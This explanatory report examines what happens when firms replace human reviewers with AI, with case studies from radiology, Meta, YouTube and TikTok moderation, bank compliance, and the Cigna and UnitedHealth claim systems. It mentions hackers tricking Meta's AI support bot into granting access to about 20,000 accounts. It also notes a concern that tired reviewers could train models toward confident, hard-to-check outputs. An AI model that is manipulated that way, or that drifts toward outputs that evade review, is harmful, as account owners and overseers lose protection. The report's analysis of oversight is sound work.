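If radiologists learn only from the AI's failures, a hospital with a very reliable AI would have to involve them in almost every case to keep their skill, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying the AI. If they also learn from checking its correct work, the share of cases they need is much lower and barely rises as the AI improves. So the size of the problem depends mainly on how much people learn from checking correct work, which nobody has measured. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, thinks they learn little and cites the mammography experiment, but that experiment measured mistakes in a single test, not learning over months.

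As AI becomes more reliable, the firm gains less from keeping its workers skilled. Suppose a skilled person saves the firm $500 each time the AI fails. That skill is worth an average of $50 a case when the AI fails 10% of the time and $5 when it fails 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues prove that, in their model, a firm whose workers can't leave gives them the same amount of practice or less when the AI becomes more reliable. Better AI can therefore increase the practice people need while reducing the practice the firm is willing to pay for.

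### Where future reviewers come from

Most expert reviewers learned by doing the work they now check. Senior programmers once wrote simple code, and senior lawyers once drafted routine contracts. AI is now taking over many of these tasks. A firm that gives them to AI can hire fewer juniors, and for several years it loses nothing because its senior staff are still there. When they retire, the firm may have few people who know the work well enough to check it. Researchers call this failure to learn a skill "never-skilling", as opposed to deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had.

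Competitors can hire away the juniors a firm trains, so each firm would rather let its rivals do the training. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn. Once workers can change jobs, the firm may instead give more practice to its most skilled workers, who value practice most when choosing an employer. Juniors could then get less practice even at firms that invest in skill.

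There are signs that the first step is happening. Bauer cites research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a fall of about 20% among young software developers. In an August 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. These figures only cover employment, so they can't show whether there will be too few competent reviewers in ten years.

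The argument also assumes that people must do routine work for years to learn to review. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulators with structured practice taught specific skills better than traditional training. The oil company Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before they use AI, according to Singh and colleagues. A firm can probably train reviewers without the old junior jobs, but it would have to pay for training that it used to get as a by-product of useful work.

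### Bringing reviewers back

A firm that has replaced its reviewers may want them back after a serious error, a new law or the loss of its AI supplier. Gan and Gan's model shows how reviewers might regain their skill. In their numerical example, staff caught only 21.5% of errors when the better checker failed, and they started to retrain at once. They caught 36.2% after one period, 62.6% after five and 71.5% after ten. The length of a period is arbitrary, so the example shows the shape of the recovery but not how long it would take in a real firm.

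Training reviewers after the AI fails can't help with decisions made before the training takes effect. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each quarter without practice, and new training takes a year to have any effect. To stay above the minimum skill level until then, the team needs 1/0.9³ = 1.37 times that level when the AI fails. If the reviewers are only just good enough at that point, they will fall short by the next quarter.

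The firm can reduce its risk in the meantime by telling reviewers to stop more cases. In the same example, when the firm let false alarms rise from 5% to 20% of good cases, staff caught 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. The extra false alarms may be acceptable for a bank that can hold a payment overnight, but they are much less acceptable for a hospital. The firm can also delay decisions or suspend the service.

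When the firm tests the returning reviewers without the AI, it should use new cases similar to those the AI failed on, because these may be unlike anything the reviewers used to see. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without are enough to distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90%. That is too few to detect the skill a team loses in a single period, so a firm that wants to track a gradual decline needs larger tests or longer gaps between them.

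Keeping the skill is easier than rebuilding it. American nuclear reactor operators keep an active licence only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before going back to work. In Gan and Gan's example, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during a failure would raise total costs by about 15% for the firm with the best checker. A firm has less reason to pay this if others bear most of the harm. With a middling checker, staff catch 23% of errors at the start of a failure if the firm bears only 30% of the harm, compared with 50% if it bears all of it.

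### Repair the check or drop it

People who accept that human checking is often weak disagree about what to do. Mitchell and colleagues want to improve it. They propose that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't sway them, and that agents submit related actions for review together, to reduce approval fatigue. They want reviewers to regularly do some of the work without AI, to rotate between tasks, and to have no productivity targets that reward quick approval. They also think nobody should review an output if they benefit from its approval.

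Mitchell and colleagues also warn that weak reviewing could make AI worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, so if tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which are harder to review properly. This loop is plausible, but they do not measure it.

These proposals draw on earlier research but were not tested as a package, and the most convincing ones are expensive. A reviewer who has to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer repeats most of the original work, so the firm saves little by using AI on it. Reviewers may also resist, since some evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A firm could reasonably require reviewers to judge first in a small share of important cases, but it is unlikely to do so in millions of routine ones.

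The opposite conclusion is that the firm should drop the check. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) raises this possibility, and the trial by Goh and colleagues suggests that physicians already do so in some tasks. If an AI scores 92% alone and a doctor with the same AI scores 76%, the doctor's involvement makes the answers worse. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no AI is reliable enough to go without oversight. That reply is incomplete, because a reviewer can make even an unreliable AI's answers worse.

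Whether a reviewer improves the AI's decisions depends on how many of its errors they catch and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly overrule. Suppose the AI errs on 10% of cases and the reviewer catches 30% of the errors, about the rate in the study of messages to patients. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 30. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the check helps overall as long as the reviewer wrongly overrules fewer than 30 of the 900 correct decisions, or 3.3%. If the AI errs on only 1% of cases, the reviewer corrects three, so the check helps only if they wrongly overrule fewer than three of the 990 correct decisions, or 0.3%. Few people are that consistent when they have the power to overrule. The case for dropping a general check therefore gets stronger as AI improves, even ignoring the check's cost, unless reviewers overrule the AI only when they have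 very good reason to.

If people stop checking each case, there will still be errors that only people outside the process are likely to find. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of noticing how badly the program performed overall.

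## What happened when social media companies replaced moderators?

Social media companies have twice replaced moderators with software on a large scale, first for a few months in 2020 because of the pandemic, and again since 2025 by choice. In 2020 the software made so many mistakes that YouTube brought people back. The newer AI is much better, and Meta says it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Some of Meta's staff disagree, and the company has not published enough about its tests to show who is right.

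### The pandemic of 2020

In March 2020 platforms sent their moderators home. Most couldn't do their normal work there, because it involves private data and disturbing material. Many platforms adopted automated moderation within a month, as York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. Their organisation, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued at the time that the new systems should be highly transparent.

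YouTube let its software remove many videos that a person would normally have reviewed first. It expected more mistakes and chose to accept more wrongful removals rather than leave up more videos that broke its rules, so it assigned extra staff to appeals.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
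| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the later one, and the number of reinstated videos quadrupled. The number of wrongful removals was probably much higher than the number of reinstated videos, since most people never appeal.

In September 2020, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing reviewers back because machines could not be as precise as people. YouTube's removals fell to 7.9 million in the third quarter.

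With fewer reviewers at work, Facebook acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury, which it had relied on people to judge. The shortage of moderators probably led to more misses at Facebook, whereas at another company it led to more false alarms.

The platforms used older software and had only days to prepare, so the episode is not a good guide to how AI performs in 2026. It is more useful as evidence about appeals, which corrected some of YouTube's mistakes only because people were still there to read the appeals.

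### Meta's switch to language models

Meta began its switch gradually. In 2025 it was already using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta also wrote that the models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas". WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes this claim in an article about a separate change, the use of AI to assess the risks of new products.

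In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed current methods.

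Meta reported in its announcement that, in early tests, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. It also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. But Meta chose these examples, and it gave no results for harder categories such as hate speech or bullying.

By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) attributes these figures to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* draws on the same Financial Times article but dates the 50% to 2025. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*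 (2026) is misleading because the target is a share of review work, not of staff. A firm could automate 90% of its reviews and still need far more than 10% of its reviewers if the remaining cases took longer.

The Financial Times's sources said the switch would save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says the AI does better work. The savings figure looks high, though it may include more than reviewers' pay. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) puts the safety and security team at around 40,000 people, so saving even $2 billion a year would mean saving an average of $50,000 per person, including the people Meta plans to keep. But Meta could have a strong financial motive even if the saving were much smaller, and the AI could still do better work.

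In August, Reuters published an investigation into Project OT, a wider plan to replace Meta's employees with AI agents. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises it. Executives considered cutting some teams by as much as 60%, in two waves. On 19 May, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave, hours before Meta began the first, in which it cut about 8,000 jobs. Reuters could not establish why he called it off.

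Meta's internal data had given the company some reason to hesitate over its plan to replace staff with AI. Code changes to its internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% from the year before, but changes that reached users rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%. Meta confirmed the plan but said it had excluded several major units and that moving staff to other jobs was always an option, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*.

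This is only indirect evidence about moderation. Moderation suits AI better than writing and maintaining software, which is open-ended work, because a moderator makes the same kind of judgement thousands of times. But the investigation shows that Meta's executives planned deep cuts before they knew whether AI could do the work, which makes it harder to trust the company's promise to wait for proof that AI can moderate content.

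The first detailed complaints from inside the moderation system came in November, when Meta employees spoke to the Guardian. They described "skeleton teams", some with about half their former staff, and AI that removed legitimate posts because it missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Staff also said it had become harder for users to get mistakes fixed.

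People who speak to a newspaper are more likely to be unhappy than their colleagues, and those who fear for their jobs have a reason to think badly of the AI. But they are well placed to know that a team has disappeared or that there is no one to send an appeal to, though less so to know the overall error rate.

An outside count is consistent with this. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate in 2026 was about six times the 2025 rate. But the group can count only the cases it hears about, and it may hear about more as it becomes better known. The count also doesn't separate wrongful takedowns from correct ones.

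Hutchinson reports that in mid-2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts they did not own. The breach has little to do with moderation, since the bot helps people who can't log in and does not decide which posts break the rules. But it is relevant to human checks more generally, because someone who resets a password is supposed to make sure the request comes from the account's owner. Support staff fall for such tricks too, but a hacker who finds one that works on a bot can repeat it thousands of times before anyone notices.

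### What would "13% fewer mistakes" have to mean?

Meta has replied to its critics that, in its latest tests, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. If those results hold across its platforms, the switch improves moderation. For example, if reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, the AI would wrongly remove 87 and correctly remove 990, raising the share of correct removals from 90% to about 92%. The improvement would be modest, but at Meta's scale it would spare many people a wrongful removal.

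The staff accounts could still be accurate, because an average can hide large differences between languages. Suppose that, of every 100 mistakes reviewers make, 90 are in major languages and 10 in smaller ones. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the major languages and 50% more in the smaller ones, it makes 72 plus 15, or 87 in total, which is 13% fewer than the reviewers. Meta would have to publish results by language and by type of violation to rule this out.

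It would also have to show how serious the mistakes were. For example, if the reviewers made 100 mistakes, 5 of them serious (such as leaving up a credible death threat), and the AI made 87, 10 of them serious, the AI would have made fewer mistakes overall but twice as many serious ones.

If appeals have become harder, as staff say, that could cancel out the AI's improvement over the reviewers. For example, if users got 30 of the reviewers' 100 mistakes reversed, 70 would remain, but if they got only 15 of the AI's 87 reversed, 72 would remain.

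The claim about violations is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were in total. If reviewers find 900 of 1,000 violations, finding 10% more cuts the number missed from 100 to 10. If they find 900 of 9,000, it cuts the number missed only from 8,100 to 8,010.

Meta hasn't said which people it compared the AI with. A contractor who has a few seconds per post is easier to outperform than a specialist with time to look at the whole conversation. The result also depends on who decided which answers were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company has people label a sample of removed posts for its regular figures on wrongful removals, sometimes with two people per post and a third to settle disagreements. That would be a reasonable method for the test too, but Meta has also started to use AI to help measure how much violating material people see. If AI helped to grade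 the test, it might have made some of the same mistakes as the AI being tested.

Getting reliable results for every language would take a lot of human work. To detect a fall in wrongful removals from 10% to 8.7%, Meta would need to check roughly 7,900 removals by people and another 7,900 by the AI. In early 2025 it had one reviewer for Maltese, who would need more than six weeks of full-time work to check that many at one post a minute, with nobody to give a second opinion. Meta may not know how well its AI does in the smallest languages.

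Soon after the March announcement, the four co-chairs of the Oversight Board urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across different cultures and in conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They thought the change could bring significant benefits if it met its goals. An independent test on a random sample of posts, with results by language and severity, would be far more informative than another pair of averages.

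### What the EU figures show

Meta's reports under the Digital Services Act give the number of moderators for each EU language. For the first half of 2025, the figures for Facebook and Instagram add up to 7,932. About two thirds of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese, where Meta's teams cover the whole world. Meta had three reviewers each for Estonian and Latvian, and none for Irish. A separate global pool of about 4,600 people reviewed material such as nudity, where language hardly matters.

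Meta had about 7,700 EU moderators by March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today. That is a fall of 23%. Meta may not have counted exactly the same groups each time, but the fall fits its announced plan.

Meta's figures for early 2025 also give some idea of how people compared with the older software. The table covers ordinary posts on Facebook in the EU. The last two columns are approximate because some restored posts relate to complaints from an earlier period.

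| Reason for removal | Removed by software alone | Complaints that succeeded | Restored after a complaint, as share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Restricted goods and services | 71% | 39% | 5.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
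| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |

Complaints seldom succeeded in the two categories where people made most of the removals. They succeeded much more often for nudity, where software made nearly all of the removals. People may have made fewer wrongful removals than software did. A second reviewer may also tend to support the first on matters of judgement, such as whether a joke is bullying, whereas mistakes about nudity are obvious. Complaints succeeded least often for hateful conduct, although software made about half of those removals, so automation can't fully explain the differences.

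Languages with more reviewers did not have fewer reversals either. Meta later reversed 20.6% of automated removals in Spanish, which had 3,045 reviewers, and 6.4% in Estonian, which had three. Reversals depend partly on how often people complain and how carefully someone reads the complaint, so a low rate in a small language could mean accurate software or a weak appeals process.

In the same period, Meta received 491 decisions on Facebook disputes from independent settlement bodies. Of these, 295 reversed Meta's decision, and Meta reported implementing the decisions in only 32% of disputes. A reversal does not always prove that Meta made an error. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, sometimes rules for the user because the platform never sent it the post, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

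Using the figures to compare Meta's performance before and after the switch is even harder, because the company changed its rules at about the same time, deciding in January 2025 to remove less. By the summer, it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). In the EU, the amount of moderation on Instagram fell by 74% over 2025, according to a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, cited in the Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. A platform that removes far fewer posts will wrongly remove fewer, whether people or AI review them. Changes this large would make a 13% difference between people and AI almost impossible to see in the published totals.

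Moderation software can also suddenly start making far more mistakes, which rarely happens with a human team. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period".

Outsiders could check Meta's promise to keep people on appeals against account closures. In the first half of 2025, users in the EU made 3.8 million complaints about closed Facebook accounts, and Meta restored 861,537 accounts. If a reviewer took six minutes over each complaint, Meta would need about 370 full-time reviewers, which it could easily afford. If its reports showed far fewer people on these appeals and no fall in complaints, most of the human review would probably be in name only.

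### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has gone further than Meta in automating removals. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). The remaining 3% or so amounts to about 5.6 million videos, or 62,000 a day, and doesn't include videos that a person watched and left up.

TikTok has cut moderators in several countries. In October 2024 it cut several hundred jobs in Malaysia, many of them in moderation. In 2025 it moved to close a team of about 150 in Berlin, where staff went on strike in July. That August it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. TikTok said it was concentrating this work in fewer places and using more AI, and that some of the London work would go to other European offices and outside contractors. So AI did not replace all of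 these people, and some of the saving may come from cheaper labour.

TikTok announced the London cuts about a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition. Former moderators have brought legal claims accusing the company of trying to stop them from organising, which TikTok denies. The dispute is about why TikTok dismissed them, so a ruling would not show whether its software moderates well.

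Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators protect the public from what the algorithms miss. Her account explains why a low share of removals can understate moderators' importance, since they review the videos that the software could not settle. She also said she had to watch terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse, which is a strong argument for automation.

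### The case for replacing moderators

Content moderation can injure the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. In Kenya, doctors diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who had worked for an outsourcing company. Because these moderators were taking part in a lawsuit, their diagnoses do not show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, but the number of serious cases is still large. Under the keep-or-remove rule, this harm counts against keeping the human check. A firm that uses contractors may bear little of the harm, in which case it will underestimate the check's drawbacks.

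Meta plans to give AI the "repetitive reviews of graphic content". That seems right wherever the AI is about as accurate as people, and arguably even where it is slightly worse. Wrongly removing a video of surgery does some harm, but the video can be restored after an appeal, while a moderator may live with the effects of the job for years.

Volume is another good reason to use AI. Users in the EU made more than 10 million complaints of all kinds to Facebook in six months (a few of the categories also include Instagram), or about 58,000 a day, and complaints are only a small part of moderation. No company could pay people to look at every post. AI also applies a rule more consistently than thousands of reviewers in different offices, and it can connect signals that a reviewer would have little reason to act on individually. In Meta's example, someone logs into an account from a new location,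 changes the password and edits the profile.

Speed matters most for the worst material. After a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours and blocked 1.2 million of them before anyone saw them. Human reviewers could not have done that. But Facebook's software had not recognised the original broadcast, and the company learned of it from the police and a user's report. Newer AI might well have caught it, though attacks unlike anything in its training data are still hard to detect.

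AI could also help people who post in languages that platforms have neglected. Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The staff who spoke to the Guardian thought the AI was weakest in these neglected languages, but even a poor system may be better than nothing for someone whose language had no reviewer.

People still see this material after a company replaces moderators with AI. Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions and has people check samples of the results, so someone still has to look at new kinds of abuse. If the AI takes over the easy cases and leaves the disturbing ones, each remaining reviewer could see more of the worst material in a day than before. Meta could prevent this by limiting how much each person sees, but it would then need more reviewers than the number of remaining cases alone would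 require.

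## What happened in compliance, insurance and public benefits?

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money, and a benefits agency that wrongly finds a debt can collect it, whereas a social media company gains nothing by removing the wrong post. In the keep-or-remove rule, the insurer's or agency's private loss from such an error is negative, so it has a reason to drop a careful reviewer even if the reviewer works for free. In product reviews and bank compliance, the main attractions of automation are speed and lower staff costs.

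### Product risk reviews at Meta

For years, reviewers at Meta had to approve each new feature before launch, after checking whether it could invade users' privacy, harm children or spread false information. The privacy part of this review has a legal basis. Meta has been under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, since 2012, and a 2019 settlement, which also cost the company $5 billion, requires it to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product.

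In May 2025, Allyn and Bond of the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the plan, the team that builds a feature fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI, which lists the risks and the steps the team must take to address them. The team itself then confirms that it has taken those steps. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

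Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim was to "simplify decision-making". Meta told the reporters that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audited them. But the documents indicate that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Decisions for the EU would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

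Many of these reviews probably concern trivial changes, and automating those makes sense. But the AI can assess only what the product team reports in the questionnaire, and Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A human reviewer from another team had no launch date to meet and could ask about things the engineers had not thought of.

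In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Protti explained that technology could now handle routine processes, Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*.

Five months later, Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, wrote that AI "doesn't replace human judgement" but also that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases, he wrote, the AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems. His two statements can both be true if the experts double-check only a sample, but he doesn't give its size. Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year. If it conducts 30,000 and people examine a tenth of them, they examine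 about 12 each working day.

It is too early to say whether the reviews have become worse. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that AI can't assess risks that depend on who will use a product and in what setting, but neither EPIC nor Meta offers any measurements. Meta could settle much of the argument by having both the AI and a human team review a few hundred old proposals, including some that later caused trouble.

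### Money-laundering alerts at banks

Banks must report customers they suspect of money laundering. Software monitors transactions and raises an alert when, for example, someone makes several cash deposits just below the amount that triggers an automatic report. An analyst closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who decides whether the bank should report the customer.

Most money-laundering alerts are false alarms because launderers are rare. Suppose a bank has a million customers, 1,000 of whom launder money, and its software flags 80% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else. The software flags 800 launderers and 19,980 honest customers, so 96% of the alerts are false.

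Actual figures look similar. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) reports a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, of its members and others. The respondents had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, equal to 4% of the alerts. At the typical bank, the authorities followed up on about 4% of the reports. The institute lobbies for lighter rules, so it has a reason to stress the waste, and a report that nobody follows up today may still help an investigation later. But an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right most of the time, so staying attentive is as hard as it is for someone checking a very accurate AI.

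An AI that closed the obvious false alarms would therefore save banks much tedious work. Jullum and colleagues (2020) tested part of the idea in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, using data from Norway's largest bank, DNB. Their model picked out suspicious transactions better than the bank's existing method, and it performed better when the training data included alerts that analysts had investigated and closed. Nobody knows which customers really laundered money, so Jullum and colleagues had to judge the model by how well it predicted which transactions the bank had reported. If the bank had always missed a certain kind of launderer, the model could miss it too and still score well.

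American regulators encouraged banks to try AI in a joint statement in 2018, and said that a trial that exposed gaps in a bank's controls would not necessarily lead to penalties. Published error rates for alerts that AI closes without human review are hard to find. In the Netherlands, a court sided largely with the online bank bunq in 2022 in a dispute with the central bank over its use of AI to check customers. In 2025, the central bank fined bunq €2.6 million for poorly investigating warning signs in 2021 and 2022. The fine doesn't show whether the software or the staff were at fault.

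The clearest warning comes from older software. According to US prosecutors, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its system could raise, based on how many staff it had to read them. The bank tested transactions just below the cut-off, found that it was missing suspicious activity, and then stopped the tests. In 2018 it agreed to pay $613 million in penalties. The cap kept many suspicious cases from reaching an analyst, even though the bank had not replaced any analysts with machines. A bank that uses AI to close alerts can keep cases from analysts in the same way by adjusting a score.

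TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years while managers held compliance budgets flat. Such fines mean that the bank itself loses money when its monitoring fails, which is probably the main reason banks still employ so many analysts.

### A doctor's signature at Cigna

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records and interviews with former staff to investigate how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, did these reviews. They describe a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which is more than a decade old and much simpler than modern AI. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna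 accepts for each illness. When a claim doesn't match, the software marks it for refusal, and a doctor signs a batch of refusals without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said.

Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months.

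Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created PxDx, said manually reviewing every refusal would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. He believes the system has saved billions of dollars, and argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. Cigna told the reporters that it built PxDx to speed up payment of routine claims, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that patients have already had the treatment when a claim is refused, so the refusal affects only who pays.

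Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims because reviewing and refusing one could cost a few hundred dollars, more than the claim itself. In 2014 its managers considered adding a test for nerve damage to PxDx's list. Cigna was paying every claim for the test without review. Managers estimated that PxDx would refuse about 17,800 of these claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Refusing them through the ordinary process would have cost more than it saved. Besides replacing doctors' work, automation made it profitable to refuse claims that Cigna would otherwise have paid.

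Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If an insurer wrongly refuses $300 claims, and 5% of patients appeal and all of them win, it keeps an average of $285 per claim, less the cost of the appeals. If a doctor read the file and corrected the mistake, the insurer would lose that money and also have to pay for the doctor's time. The incentive is weaker when Cigna only administers a plan for an employer, because the employer keeps the savings. Some employers may also leave if their staff complain enough.

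Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. Most people would have given up over that amount. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, which he was unlikely to have without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and decided in his favour.

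Cigna kept the signature because the law required a doctor's decision, and a regulator can check whether a letter carries a doctor's name much more easily than whether the doctor read the file. At $150 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs five cents, while five minutes costs $12.50. A firm can therefore save money by keeping the signature and dropping the review. The letter looks the same to the patient, and the doctor can still be blamed. Some Cigna executives had worried that the system fell into a "legal gray zone", according to a former official, but the company's lawyers approved it.

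Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna called the case "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*). In March 2025 the judge let part of the case continue but dismissed the claims for denial of benefits, with permission to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also accepted that three of the plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

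*Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that one named plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two. Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to seek permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

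### Predicted recovery times at UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken's estate and other patients or their families are suing the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, over a program called nH Predict. The program, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how long that patient will need care.

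These patients had Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the government's health cover for older people. The human check is a doctor, whom naviHealth calls a medical director. Its "care coordinators", clinical staff such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. If they are unsure, they pass the case to a medical director. NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company maintains that only medical directors refuse care and that they don't rely on nH Predict.

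Even on that account, the program influences when the company considers stopping payment. Care coordinators make the final choice of when to review a patient's stay, but they use the program's estimates to help them choose. A doctor can then decide the case honestly, but a patient whose estimate was 17 days may face that decision sooner than one whose estimate was 30.

The plaintiffs allege much more direct control. Potter writes, citing the news site STAT, that internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. A reviewer under that target has a strong reason to follow the program's prediction, regardless of who officially makes the decision.

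The plaintiffs' best-known figure, an "error rate" of 90%, is weaker evidence. It is the share of appealed refusals that the insurer or others reversed, and people tend to appeal when they have a good case. The complaint claims that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Rogin gives the same rate for the 49 million refusals insurers issued in 2021, according to federal data. That rate may be too low for Medicare Advantage, where patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023.

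The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained better figures on refusals from the company. The table shows the share of requests for advance approval that UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans initially refused, based on the subcommittee's majority staff report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), and its follow-up letter to the insurer (2026).

| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 | June 2024 |
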